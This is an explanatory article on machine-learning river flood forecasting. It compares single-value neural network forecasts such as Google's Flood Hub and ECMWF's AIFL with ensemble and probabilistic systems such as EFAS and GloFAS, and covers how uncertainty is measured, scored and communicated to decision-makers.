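# Machine-learning flood warnings: when critical decisions need wider uncertainty bands and ensembles

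## How flood forecasts are made and how their uncertainty is measured

A river flood forecast uses the weather of past months and the rain expected in the coming days to estimate how high a river will rise and when. National agencies have long made these forecasts with models that simulate how water moves through soil and channels. Neural networks now make them too. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system that publishes seven-day forecasts in over 80 countries. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), has also built its own neural network.

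Suppose a town floods when its river reaches 5.0 metres, and the model predicts a crest of 4.9 metres for tomorrow night. If the forecast is ten centimetres too low, the town will flood. An official has to decide this afternoon whether to evacuate, but the 4.9-metre prediction alone doesn't show how likely such an error is.

Forecasts can fall very close to a flood threshold. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from ECMWF's network during Storm Henk in January 2024. One day ahead, the network forecast a flow of 55.5 cubic metres per second at the Straimont gauge in Belgium, less than one per cent above the threshold of 55.1 for a flood expected once in five years. The river peaked at 56.5, so the network had correctly predicted that the flow would exceed the threshold. For the following day, it predicted about 70, but the river carried 53.

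### From rain to warning

Every flood forecast is made in a chain of steps, each of which adds error. First, a weather model predicts how much rain will fall, where and when. *Reimagining How Flood Warnings Can Inform Decision-Making and Community Actions* (Tran, Huan and colleagues, 2026) identifies extreme rain and small convective storms as the cases where those predictions remain most uncertain. Forecasts also become less accurate further ahead. Taccari and colleagues gave their network weather forecasts for one to ten days ahead and changed nothing else. Beyond day five, the discharge forecast at the typical station was worse than assuming the river's average flow. The volumes stayed roughly right, but the timing became inaccurate. At Straimont, the forecast of 27 December missed the flood because the weather forecast it used had too little rain, arriving too late.

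A catchment model then turns the rain into discharge, the volume of water passing a point on the river per unit of time. Hydrologists often divide discharge by the area of the basin and give it in millimetres per day, like rainfall. The same storm can produce very different floods depending on how wet the soil is, how much snow lies on it and how full the reservoirs are, and forecasters know all of these only roughly. Baste, Lerch and colleagues (2026) report in *The need for uncertainty* that about 100 mm of rain fell in a day 27 times in the training years of their Swiss records, but discharge exceeded 40 mm per day in only six of those cases. Tran and colleagues add that the operation of dams and drains also alters floods, even when the weather is the same.

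Whether a street floods depends on the water level, so hydrologists use a rating curve to convert forecast discharge into level. Gauging stations record the level continuously. Crews occasionally measure the speed of the current across the channel and calculate the discharge, and hydrologists draw a curve through the pairs of values. Di Baldassarre and Montanari (2009), in *Uncertainty in river discharge observations*, put the error of one careful measurement at about 5%. The larger problem is that crews mostly measure in ordinary conditions, so the top of the curve is extrapolated.

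To measure the error from extending a rating curve beyond the flows it was fitted to, researchers simulated a 330-kilometre reach of the Po in Italy with a hydraulic model. They fitted the curve to flows between 1,000 and 6,000 cubic metres per second and compared it with the model's own relation between water level and flow. Within that range, the curve's error averaged 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. From 6,500 to 12,000 cubic metres per second, which covers floods from about the 5-year to the 100-year size, it averaged 11.5%. For a flow of 10,000, that is more than 1,100 cubic metres per second in either direction. The researchers held the river bed fixed, so these figures leave out the effects of erosion and silt, which shift the curve on many real rivers.

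A forecast must cross a threshold before anyone issues a warning. Some thresholds are physical, such as the top of a levee. Many are based on return periods. A 100-year flood, for example, has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. Hydrologists estimate its size by fitting a statistical curve to the highest flow of each year on record and reading off the 100-year level. Records are short for this purpose. GloFAS derives its 100-year levels from 44 years of data, so the curve has to extend to 2.3 times the length of the record, according to *Hapi* (2026), which presents a rival forecasting model. *Propagation of rating curve uncertainty in design flood estimation* (2016) found that, at eight Norwegian gauges, short records contributed more to the uncertainty of such levels than the rating curve did.

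A model that generally underestimates river flow will also underestimate the floods in its simulated past. Forecasters therefore often compare its output with thresholds calculated from that simulated past, which cancels a steady bias. At Straimont, the network's own 20-year flood level was about 30% below the level calculated from gauge records. The January peak was a 20-year flood on the network's scale but roughly a 5-year flood on the gauge's.

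The warning still has to reach people who can act on it. More than 220 people died in the July 2021 floods in western Europe, although warning systems were running. Tran and colleagues report that many residents in Germany and Belgium did not get the official warnings in time.

### What a neural network learns from weather and river records

A conventional catchment model tracks how much water a basin stores and how that water moves. Conceptual models divide the basin into a few stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater, and use simple equations for the flows between them. Physics-based models solve the equations of motion for water in soil and channels. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, states the rule behind this accounting: storage changes only through flows, and whatever leaves one store enters another or crosses the boundary of the basin. The modeller chooses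 the equations and then fits their parameters to past discharge, usually for one basin at a time.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has no stores and no rule about conserving water. It reads the weather day by day and carries forward a list of numbers that serves as its memory. Three "gates", each a set of values between 0 and 1, control that memory. The network computes them from the day's weather and its own previous output. In symbols:

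c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

h(t) = o(t) · tanh c(t)

Here c is the memory and g is the new information from today's weather. The gate f sets how much of the old memory is kept, i sets how much of the new information is added, and o sets how much passes to the output h. The predicted discharge is a weighted sum of the entries of h. Each entry lies between −1 and 1, so there is an upper limit on the discharge the network can predict.

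Training begins with random weights. The computer repeatedly predicts the discharge for past periods, compares the predictions with gauge measurements and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Because a network predicts better when it retains information about last month's rain, training shifts the memory towards retaining whatever in the past weather matters for today's flow. This includes accumulated snow and wet ground, although nobody programs either into the network.

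ECMWF's version uses 180 days of data on five weather variables: rain, temperature, air pressure and two measures of radiation. It also uses 203 fixed attributes of each basin, including elevation, slope, soil and land cover. Taccari and colleagues trained it on 40 years of reconstructed weather at 18,588 gauging sites. They then trained it again on weather forecasts from 2016 to 2019, because forecasts contain kinds of errors that reconstructions don't.

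The fixed attributes make the method usable where no gauge exists. Only a few per cent of the world's watersheds have a gauge. Without a discharge record, forecasters cannot calibrate a conventional model directly and must borrow parameters from a similar basin. An LSTM trained on thousands of basins can learn how steep basins respond differently from flat ones, or clay soils from sandy ones. For an ungauged basin, the forecaster supplies the local weather and the attributes from global maps, and the network applies what it has learned from other basins.

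Nearing and colleagues tested this on 5,680 gauges, withholding a tenth at a time and predicting flow at the withheld gauges in years also excluded from training. For floods with a 2-year return period, the network's same-day estimates were better than those of GloFAS at 70% of the gauges compared. Its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates for floods with return periods of up to 5 years. GloFAS had an advantage in the comparison because its developers had calibrated it on some of the test gauges. Nobody can check the network's accuracy at a site that has never had a gauge.

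The LSTM can still outperform newer designs. In *Evaluating Transformer and LSTM Frameworks for Prediction in Ungauged Basins*, Akinrele, Halgren and colleagues (2026) found that it was better overall at inferring upstream flow than a Transformer, the architecture behind large language models. However, they used simulated rivers rather than measured ones.

### One number, a distribution or an ensemble

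The 4.9 metres in the example is a single-value forecast. A predictive distribution would give a probability to every possible level, and might show the official a 40% chance of the water passing 5.0 metres. Whether 40% is enough to evacuate depends on how the cost of evacuating compares with the loss it would prevent. Forecasters can also estimate this probability with an ensemble, by running the model many times with different weather, starting conditions or settings. If 20 of 50 runs, called members, go over 5.0 metres, the estimate is 40%. That fraction is a fair estimate only if the members differ as much as real outcomes do.

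Changing the last layer of an LSTM lets it forecast a distribution instead of a single value. The simplest of three versions that Baste and colleagues built outputs two numbers for each day, the centre and width of a bell-shaped curve. Google's network outputs the parameters of a lopsided curve, which suits rivers because they can rise much further above their usual level than they can fall below it. However, when Nearing and colleagues measured the network's skill, they used the middle value of the curve, averaged over three separately trained networks. Their results therefore measure the skill of a single-value forecast and do not show how good the distributions are. Averaging the members of any ensemble may likewise improve the central estimate, but it discards the spread.

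Agencies use both single-value and ensemble forecasts. The US National Water Model produces a single-value forecast for the next 18 hours and a six-member ensemble for up to ten days ahead, according to Tran and colleagues.

An uncertainty band can represent one kind of error well and leave out another, so it helps to know which errors it includes. One source of error is the weather forecast, and ensembles of weather forecasts represent that uncertainty. Another is the flood model itself, through its structure and the parameters it happens to reach in training. Taccari and colleagues repeated their whole training with different random starts, keeping the rivers and weather the same. The accuracy score at a typical station varied by about 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect and the median station scored 0.66.

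Measurement is the remaining source of uncertainty. Di Baldassarre and Montanari observe that hydrologists have often treated it as negligible. It affects both the training and the testing of a network, because the discharges used for both come from rating curves. If a curve gives discharges that are 10% too low in big floods, the network learns to predict 10% too low. The test does not reveal this error because it compares the predictions with discharges from the same curve.

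Running a weather ensemble through one fixed network therefore produces a spread that reflects only the uncertainty in the weather forecast. Baste and colleagues, by contrast, trained and tested their networks on observed rain, so their bands reflect errors in the models and records but not in rain forecasts. In live use, with rain still days away, those bands would be too narrow unless forecasters added the uncertainty in the rain forecast.

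### How to score a probability

A probability forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, which can only be checked over many forecasts. If a town floods after a forecast gave a 40% chance, that one flood doesn't show whether 40% was accurate. If 100 forecasts each give a 90% band, running from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the forecast distribution, about 90 of the outcomes should fall inside their bands. If only 70 do, the bands are too narrow, a fault known as under-dispersion.

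Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster could issue the same band every day, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all the river's past levels, and about 90% of outcomes would fall inside it. The official with the 4.9-metre crest would learn nothing from it. A forecast also needs to be sharp, meaning that its distribution is narrow. Baste and colleagues adopt the usual statistical aim of making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

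The probability integral transform (PIT) histogram checks calibration across the whole predicted distribution, whereas a 90% band checks it at only two points. Each forecast contributes one value, which is the share of its predicted distribution that lay below the level the river reached. An outcome at the 80th percentile gives 0.8. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the histogram is flat. A U shape means that outcomes fall too often near the edges of the distributions, so the distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. If the values cluster near 1, the river often rises higher than predicted.

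The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) puts calibration and sharpness into one number, and lower is better. For a predicted cumulative distribution F and an outcome y,

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ y)]² dz,

where the second term is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. The score is the squared gap between the forecast and a perfect one, added up over all levels. Say the river reaches 5.0 metres. A forecast that gave equal chances to 4.5 and 5.5 metres scores 0.25 metres. One that gave equal chances to 3 and 7 scores 1.0, a penalty for vagueness. A single-value forecast of 4.5 scores 0.5, its plain error, which means that the CRPS can compare forecasts of both kinds.

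The CRPS can still favour a less calibrated model. In the Swiss test, the network with the best average CRPS scored 0.50 mm per day, against 0.53 for the runner-up, but its PIT histogram was less even. Its bars departed from flat by 25% on average, compared with 18% for the runner-up. Baste and colleagues attribute the network's lead to narrower bands around the middle of the distribution. They also averaged the scores over every day of a 20-year test, and on most days no river is in flood.

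Hydrologists more often quote the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which applies to single-value forecasts:

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the observed flow and its mean)

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that does no better than predicting the river's average flow scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Neural networks and conventional models now get similar scores. On British catchments, Xia's process-based model had a median score of 0.863, compared with 0.862 and 0.869 for two kinds of LSTM, and it scored higher than both in Australia. Averages of three LSTMs still scored slightly higher than the process-based ensemble.

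None of this reveals much about floods. The NSE pools years of days, so a model can get most of its score from predicting ordinary rises and the seasonal cycle. Squared error also favors forecasts near the average. For example, if 27 storms look alike in the data, but six bring a discharge of 50 mm per day and the rest bring 15, the forecast with the smallest squared error is the average, about 23, for all of them. That forecast misses all six floods. The Swiss results show a similar pattern. The single-value LSTM had a median NSE of 0.87, the best of the four networks, but on the highest 0.1% of flows its forecasts were too low about 94% of the time, by 21 mm per day on average. Some of that shortfall comes from the test itself, because selecting the days with the highest flows favors days when the river ran higher than expected.

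It makes more sense to evaluate warnings by counting events. Recall is the share of actual floods that the system predicted; the rest are misses. Precision is the share of its warnings that were followed by a flood; the rest are false alarms. Issuing warnings more readily can raise recall but lower precision, and issuing them less readily can do the opposite, so researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean.

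These figures depend heavily on the scoring rules. For 5-year floods, Taccari and colleagues found that ECMWF's network had a recall of 14% and a precision of 86% when they judged its output against its own 5-year level. Against the 5-year level from the gauges, recall rose to 35% and precision fell to 37%. For 10-year floods, the network caught none when judged against its own level and had a precision of 100%, which suggests that it issued no warnings that could have been wrong. They also required the predicted and observed floods to fall on the same day, whereas Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2023) allowed two days either way in *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, the preprint of the Google study. A flood that arrives a day later than predicted therefore counts as a hit for Google's network but as both a miss and a false alarm for ECMWF's.

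## The case for requiring probabilities in every serious warning

On this view, forecasters should include a probability in every serious flood warning. Krzysztofowicz (2001), in *The Case for Probabilistic Forecasting in Hydrology*, pointed out that people had argued for probabilities in forecasting for almost a century, yet most operational river forecasts still gave a single value and most research went into improving that value. Krzysztofowicz argued that probabilities let forecasters be more honest about what they know, let agencies base flood warnings on risk, make rational decisions possible, and bring economic benefits.

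In the conference abstract *Bayesian Theory of Probabilistic River Forecasting*, Krzysztofowicz says that rational decisions about warnings or reservoirs require a probability distribution covering the total uncertainty, not just one source of it. Agencies would not have to replace their models, because the proposed method builds a distribution around any catchment model that outputs a single value.

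By the end of that decade, forecasters were increasingly driving river models with ensembles of weather forecasts, a shift that Cloke and Pappenberger reviewed in *Ensemble flood forecasting* (2009). Baste and colleagues have since extended the argument to neural networks. They argue that a network that outputs one number will tend to underestimate rare floods, because nobody knows the rain, the snow and the state of the soil exactly. They grant that one number would be enough if forecasters had that knowledge, since a river obeys deterministic physics.

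### Why the best average forecast misses the flood

Their illustration is a set of ten similar storms, only one of which causes an extreme flood. Suppose nine of them produce a discharge of 20 mm per day and the tenth produces 120, and that the town floods at 80. The storms look the same in the data, so the network must give the same forecast for all ten. These are the errors it would make with three possible forecasts:

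| Forecast for all ten storms (mm per day) | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 30 | 900 | 18 |
| 120 | 9,000 | 90 |

A network trained on squared error predicts 30, the average, although none of the storms produced 30. Training on absolute error is worse for the town, because the best forecast is then the median, 20. A predictive distribution would give a 90% chance of 20 and a 10% chance of 120.

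The average squared error of any forecast *a* for these storms has two parts:

average squared error = 900 + (a − 30)²

The 900 is the variance of the ten outcomes, and the other term measures how far the forecast lies from their average. A longer record or a larger network can reduce only the second term. With ten thousand such storms to learn from, the network would just predict 30 more reliably.

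Only information that separates the storms can reduce the first term. Suppose a soil-moisture measurement shows that five of the storms, including the one that caused the flood, fell on wet ground. The network now predicts 40 for the wet storms and 20 for the dry ones, and its average squared error falls from 900 to 800. But even for the wet storms, it predicts only half the level at which the town floods. The predictive distribution also improves, and is more useful to the town, because the chance of a flood rises to 20% on wet ground and falls to zero on dry ground.

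A distribution lets an official tell this situation from a safer one. A different kind of storm might always produce between 25 and 35 mm per day, which would not endanger the town, but its single-value forecast would also be 30 mm. The distribution can't show which of the ten storms will cause the flood, so an official who evacuates at a 10% chance will still evacuate ten times for one flood.

Forecasters could keep issuing a single number but choose a higher one. For example, they could train a network to predict the 95th percentile, which is 120 for the ten storms. The network would then catch the flood but raise nine false alarms. Its developers would have set the same policy for a hospital beside the river, where it may be sensible, and for a car park, where it may be a poor one.

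### Who chooses the risk

Krzysztofowicz's appeal to honesty leads to a division of labor between forecasters and the people who use their forecasts. Forecasters know how the river may behave, but they usually don't know what it costs a factory to stop production or a care home to move its residents. Research on probabilistic forecasting in flood management therefore starts from the differences between users. *Probabilistic forecasting and the reshaping of flood risk management* (2016) explains that the same flood costs different people different amounts, and that someone whose protective measures are expensive compared with the likely loss may need more certainty before acting.

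Suppose moving a herd costs a farmer 2% of the farm's potential flood losses, while shutting down costs a factory 30% of its own. At a 10% chance of flooding, the farmer has good reason to act and the factory doesn't. A forecast of 30 mm per day would lead both to do nothing, and a forecast of 120 mm would lead both to act. Either way, a forecaster who doesn't know their costs gives one of them bad advice.

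Even people with the same costs differ in their attitudes to risk. In PreventionWeb's *Uncertainty aware water risk models could improve flood and drought preparedness*, the researcher Wani says that people can apply their own aversion to risk or loss only if they know how uncertain the forecast is.

People still allow for uncertainty when a forecast leaves it out. A cautious forecaster may add a margin before issuing the number, and a cautious mayor may add another, neither knowing what the other has done. In 1997, Grand Forks, North Dakota, prepared for a forecast crest of 49 feet, and the Red River rose about five feet higher. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* makes the general point that decision-makers need to know how confident their experts are and how far to trust that confidence. Some experts know the limits of their knowledge well and others are habitually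 overconfident, and the only way to tell them apart is to check explicit statements of uncertainty against what later happened.

The argument is weaker for decisions that a whole community must share. A farmer can choose a personal level of risk, but the households below a dam can't each choose whether its operator releases water. Baste and colleagues accept that flood managers must eventually turn any distribution into a yes-or-no decision. They write that if the distribution is well calibrated, this decision reflects the risk the decision-makers are willing to take. Probabilities then move the decision from the modeller to a public official who can explain it and answer for it, though residents may still have no say.

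### How operational systems produce a probability

The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) and its global counterpart, GloFAS, produce flood probabilities by running many weather forecasts through a river model. *European Flood Awareness System Flash Flood Products* (Sprokkereef, 2026) describes EFAS as supporting national forecasting authorities with complementary information.

EFAS uses 73 weather forecasts, according to ECMWF's *Flood Summary Products*. Of these, 51 come from ECMWF's global ensemble and 20 from COSMO, a regional ensemble that reaches five days ahead and covers only part of the EFAS area. The other two are single-value forecasts, one from the German weather service and one from AIFS, ECMWF's AI weather model. The river model LISFLOOD turns each weather forecast into a discharge forecast for up to ten days. EFAS then checks which discharge forecasts exceed the river's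 2-year, 5-year and 20-year flood levels.

The system combines the four sources with weights rather than counting all 73 forecasts equally. In simplified form,

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

where each p is the share of one source's forecasts above the threshold and the weights w add up to 1. For a single-value forecast, p can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the weights were 0.5 for the ECMWF ensemble, 0.3 for COSMO and 0.1 for each single-value forecast. If 20 of the 51 ECMWF members, 10 of the 20 COSMO members and the AIFS forecast exceeded the threshold, the total probability would be about 45%. If the AIFS forecast came out slightly lower and fell below the threshold, the total would drop to 35%.

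The weights therefore matter, and the first weight for AIFS was temporary. ECMWF added the model to both systems on 10 September 2025. Zsoter, Chevallier and colleagues report in *AI takes CEMS flood forecasting into a new era* that in EFAS it replaced an older single-value forecast and took over the weight ECMWF had derived from that forecast's skill. They planned to recalculate the weights once AIFS had a long enough record. They also found that its rain forecasts improved least for extreme events, partly because its grid was coarser, at 28 km versus 9 km for the physics-based model.

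GloFAS calculates probability more simply. ECMWF's *Hydrological Products* defines it as the percentage of ensemble members that exceed a given return period over a 30-day horizon.

Both systems also set a minimum probability for highlighting a flood on their maps. GloFAS marks a river outlet in a warning color when the chance of exceeding one of its flood levels reaches 20%. On the EFAS summary map, the minimum is 50% for a 2-year flood and 30% for a 5-year or 20-year flood. The storm with a 10% chance of flooding the town would not stand out on either map. Users can look up the underlying numbers, but anyone who looks only at the map accepts a level of risk that the designers chose.

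Counting ensemble members misses errors in the river model, because all the members share them. At gauging stations, EFAS applies a statistical correction that estimates errors from the river model and the weather separately, then combines them. Matthews (2025), in *Post-processing large-scale river discharge forecasts at ungauged locations*, found that the correction improved forecasts most on large rivers, where errors in the river model dominate. Because that correction works only where there is a gauge, Matthews developed another method that spreads the corrections along the river network. It improved forecasts at ungauged places up to five days ahead.

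The US National Weather Service's Hydrologic Ensemble Forecast Service makes statistical corrections before and after it runs its river model. Beforehand, it compares past forecasts of rain and temperature with the weather that followed, and uses the differences to correct the new weather ensemble. Afterward, it uses the river model's past errors to adjust the discharge ensemble and to add the uncertainty that the weather members can't represent. This comes closer to the total uncertainty that Krzysztofowicz asks for, but both corrections depend on records that contain few very large floods.

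### Earlier notice of real floods

An ensemble can give earlier notice of a flood because a storm a week away may appear in only a few members. A single-value forecast either includes the storm or doesn't, and the ensemble average dilutes it. Forecasters who look at all the members can see that a flood is possible and watch whether more members show the storm in later forecasts.

*TIGGE* (2008), an ECMWF case study, reconstructed forecasts of the October 2007 river flooding in Romania by feeding seven weather ensembles into the river model used by EFAS. With such forecasts, authorities could have been on alert as early as eight days before the flooding. Baste and colleagues cite work by Bálint and colleagues, who found that sets of river forecasts made it easier to issue warnings at Devín and Budapest for the Danube flood of August 2002.

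These cases show that early notice is possible, but not how often it would be wrong, because researchers chose floods that had already happened. They didn't count the weeks in which a few ensemble members predicted a flood that never came. *Operational flood forecasting* (2008), an earlier version of Cloke and Pappenberger's review, also critiques the main case studies in which researchers claim that ensembles add value.

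Better evidence comes from long runs of forecasts that include uneventful weeks. Baste and colleagues cite Roulin's 2007 study of two Belgian catchments, where probabilistic forecasts had higher skill and greater economic value than single-value ones. Roulin estimated the value with a model that compares the cost of protection with the loss it prevents. Two catchments are a small sample for a general rule, but the estimate did count the cost of the ensembles' false alarms.

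Forecasters can reduce those false alarms by waiting for a signal to persist. Cloke, Thielen and colleagues (2009) report in *Progress in the implementation of Hydrological Ensemble Prediction Systems (HEPS) in Europe* that an analysis of two years of EFAS forecasts suggested this benefit. However, waiting for the next forecast to confirm the last one uses up some of the extra time.

### A probability must be right, and someone must use it

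A stated 10% chance helps the town only if it is well calibrated. If the true chance is 30%, an official who would evacuate at 20% does not evacuate, and is more confident in that decision than a forecast of 30 mm per day with no probability would have justified. The danger is greatest for the largest floods. In the Swiss test, about a third of the very highest flows exceeded the 99th percentile of even the best-calibrated network.

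Such probabilities are difficult to check. Cloke and colleagues consider a statistically sound evaluation of floods with return periods of 50 to 100 years practically impossible, because there will probably never be enough of them. A single gauge with 40 years of forecasts has about a one-in-three chance of having recorded at least one 100-year flood. Researchers can pool many gauges, but one storm often floods several at once, so the extra cases add less evidence than the same number of independent floods would.

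Supporters of probabilities can answer that a single-value forecast has the same errors and doesn't state them. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks one number is safer, but it doesn't make the stated 10% trustworthy. An agency that requires probabilities in every serious warning will have to publish them even for the floods where it is least able to test them.

Use has also lagged behind production. In July 2009, about ten years after European institutions began this work, only two of the six services that Cloke and colleagues surveyed, the Finnish and the Swedish, routinely used ensembles for operational flood forecasts with decision-makers involved. The reasons given for the slow uptake included heavy computing demands and the difficulty of basing a warning on a probability. A year later, *Challenges in communicating and using ensembles in operational flood forecasting* (Demeritt,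 Nobert and colleagues, 2010) still described flood forecasters as beginning to experiment with the method.

The people who would bear the losses often couldn't see the probabilities. EFAS published its maps on a password-protected site for experts. Sweden put its maps on a public website but left the pages unlisted, so that only trained users with the link would find them. The Swedish map also translated numbers into words, labelling any chance between 2% and 25% "improbable", which would include a one-in-ten chance that a storm floods a town.

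Words of this kind are unreliable, according to the UK government's literature review *Communication and Dissemination of Probabilistic Flood Forecasts*, which cites limited research suggesting that recipients often understand them differently from what the forecaster meant. The reviewers found no readily available international examples of probabilistic flood warnings that showed how people would respond. More recently, at a workshop held by Matthews, users of the statistically corrected EFAS forecasts said that the forecasts lacked local relevance and that both the forecasts and their documentation were hard to access.

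## The case for issuing one best forecast

Many towns have no river forecast to add a probability to. Loike, Nearing and Cohen (2026), in *The Next-Generation Google Flood Forecasting Model & Community Resources*, call accurate flood forecasting a primary challenge worldwide, particularly in ungauged basins. Taccari, writing for the team behind ECMWF's neural network, AIFL, concedes that it isn't perfect and doesn't replace local models where instruments are plentiful, but argues that it can extend forecasts to places other models can't currently reach. AIFL predicts one discharge for each day, and a town without any other forecast has to choose between using that prediction and having no forecast.

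Developers of single-value systems defend them as simple and far-reaching, and few object to probabilities. Part of their argument is only implicit in the design.

Having any flood warning may bring large benefits. Taccari (2026), in *Destination Earth*, a set of slides for an ECMWF training course, associates flood predictions with mortality six times lower and says that 12 hours' notice can cut economic damage by up to 60%. Both figures describe the benefit of having a forecast of any form. Google Research's *Flood Forecasting* similarly justifies its own system by saying that nobody should be surprised by a flood.

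An aid agency eventually has to decide whether to pay, whatever form the forecast takes. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, used Google's forecasts in a pilot that paid Bangladeshi villagers before floods arrived. Diaz and Royz quote GiveDirectly's interim country director, Abir Chowdhury, as saying that agencies in Bangladesh usually set the trigger for such payments for a whole district, whereas Google's forecasts let GiveDirectly target villages. Chowdhury is describing the benefit of local detail, but a rule that pays out once the forecast passes a set level also needs only one number. At most, this implies that a probability would add nothing, and neither GiveDirectly nor Google argues that. ECMWF's GloFAS does calculate probabilities, but it makes a similar yes-or-no choice when its map highlights one river outlet and not another.

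Taccari and colleagues give another reason to issue only alerts that are very likely to be right: false alarms erode people's trust and send out emergency crews unnecessarily.

Single-value networks also do well on the NSE, the most common measure of accuracy. For example, the single-value LSTM led in the Swiss test. This is expected, because it was trained to minimize squared error, which is what the NSE measures.

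The advantage doesn't hold everywhere. Taccari and colleagues at ECMWF compared AIFL, which they trained on squared error, with the first version of Google's model, which its developers trained to predict a distribution. At 1,218 gauges that both models cover, Google's model had a median NSE of 0.62, compared with 0.52 for AIFL. The ECMWF team attributes the difference partly to the distributional training and partly to Google's wider range of rainfall data, and the comparison can't separate the two. But it does show that a network can learn a whole distribution and still supply a good single value.

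### Google's river model

Taccari's slides list three operational systems with global coverage. GloFAS publishes an ensemble, and so does GEOGLOWS, which routes ECMWF's runoff forecasts through a global river network. The third, Google's Flood Hub, publishes one value.

Google's flood model became well known through tests that Nearing and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Li, Razavi and colleagues have since reassessed that first version in *When are AI models ready for deployment?* (2026). Flood Hub now runs version 2, which Google trained on data from nearly 16,000 gauges, up from 5,680. Cohen, Amira and colleagues described the new version in an April 2026 preprint, *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*.

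The network processes a year of past weather and then the forecast for the next seven days. For past rain, it combines ECMWF's data with satellite estimates from NASA and rain-gauge measurements compiled by the US weather agency NOAA. For the days ahead, it uses one high-resolution ECMWF forecast and one from GraphCast, an AI weather model built by Google DeepMind, rather than a weather ensemble.

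Version 1 of the model used one LSTM for the past and another for the forecast period. The first passed its internal state to the second, but these values were sometimes unusual, and the second LSTM then spent the first days of the forecast adjusting to them instead of responding to the rain. Version 2 stacks two LSTMs, and the upper one runs continuously through the past and the forecast period. Each source of weather data also passes through its own small network, and the model averages the results, skipping any missing source. A town therefore still gets a forecast when a satellite feed fails, which matters if the main argument for the system is that it provides forecasts where there would otherwise be none.

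Cohen and colleagues tested the model at just over 1,200 gauges for 2016 to 2023, each time leaving the test year and neighboring years out of the training data. For gauged basins, the median NSE was 0.83 on the day of issue and 0.64 seven days ahead. For ungauged basins, it was 0.48 seven days ahead. They also ran version 2 without GraphCast. The last column below converts each seven-day score into a typical error, expressed as a percentage of the error from always predicting the river's average flow.

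| Seven-day forecast, version 2 | Median NSE | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Gauged basins, with GraphCast | 0.64 | 60% |
| Gauged basins, without GraphCast | 0.50 | 71% |
| Ungauged basins, with GraphCast | 0.48 | 72% |
| Ungauged basins, without GraphCast | 0.37 | 79% |

At seven days, adding GraphCast improved the forecast about as much as having a local gauge to train on. In ungauged basins, the new design and the extra training gauges brought no improvement on their own. Without GraphCast, version 2 scored 0.37, the same as version 1. This weakens the argument about coverage, because places without gauges most need a global model. The model is clearly better than nothing there, but its typical error a week ahead is still almost three quarters of the error from a forecast that ignores the weather, so people who act on it have good reason to ask how wrong it might be.

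The preprint's main claim is that version 2 extends reliable forecasts by six days in gauged basins and by one day in ungauged ones. Cohen and colleagues compared version 2's forecasts with version 1's estimates for the day of issue and looked for the longest lead time at which a statistical test found no significant loss of skill. This doesn't prove that the two are equally good, although a large loss would have been hard to miss with this many basins. They measured skill by NSE over all days, so the six-day gain is not specific to flood warnings.

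### What Flood Hub shows

Flood Hub is a free public map. According to Google Research's *Flood forecasting resources*, it forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead and flash floods in densely populated areas up to 24 hours ahead. People can sign up for email alerts, and two companies, Deltares and WNI, supply the forecasts to national weather and river services that are their clients. Google's *What are the Different Models?* lists governments, the United Nations and charities as partners in distributing alerts.

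According to Bellingcat's guide for investigators, *Google Flood Hub*, river coverage as of June 2025 was more than 1,800 sites in over 80 countries, serving 460 million people. Nearing and colleagues had already reported over 80 countries in 2024, so Bellingcat's figures may have been out of date by June 2025. Google has also released simulated past flows for more than a million river locations, but these don't show where it issues live warnings.

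The display for each gauge shows current and expected water levels against danger levels. The plotted forecast is the median of the predictive distribution, as Google Research's *Our Models* explains, so it lies above a danger level exactly when the model gives more than a 50% chance of exceeding that level. Anyone who waits for the plotted line to cross the danger level is therefore waiting for a 50% chance of a flood, regardless of what protection costs them. Both the farmer and the factory in the earlier example would need to act sooner. GloFAS would have colored its map at 20%. Publishing one number still involves choosing a probability, but users can't see or change that choice.

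Flood Hub's public notices express uncertainty mainly in words. One Google notice warns that some gauges "may be more accurate than others", and another describes the flood conditions as approximate and tells users to check official sources. Programmers who download the data get a yes-or-no label for each gauge, showing whether anyone has verified the model's quality. Google's *REST Resource*, the manual for that service, advises caution where nobody has. These notices and labels help users decide how far to trust a gauge in general, but they don't show how uncertainty changes from day to day. The same model's forecast for the same gauge may be much less certain the day before a storm than in quiet weather.

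Google does use probabilities in some of its flood models. Its inundation network estimates the chance that each pixel of a map will be wet (Gauch, 2026, *AI for Global Hydrologic Modeling & Inundation Mapping*). Its flash-flood network, which Google Research introduced in 2026, estimates the probability of a flood in a region over the next day, at a resolution of 20 by 20 kilometres. The flash-flood network outputs a probability because its training data, a collection of floods reported in the news, only record whether a flood happened.

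### A predictive distribution that nobody scored

The river model calculates probabilities too. For every day and site, both versions output a weighted mixture of curves called asymmetric Laplace distributions. Each curve has two exponential slopes that meet in a peak, and the upper slope can be much gentler than the lower one. For one such curve with its peak at m, the chance that the flow exceeds some higher level T is

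P(flow > T) = (1 − τ) · exp(−τ (T − m) / s)

where s sets the width and τ is the share of the distribution below the peak. Suppose the peak is at 40 mm per day, with τ = 0.2 and s = 4, and the town floods at 80. The chance of a flood is then 0.8 × exp(−2), or about 11%. The mean of this curve is 55 and its median is 49. Flood Hub would plot 49. Cohen and colleagues would score 55, because their evaluation uses the mean. The 11% takes one line of arithmetic to extract, and it would appear in neither place.

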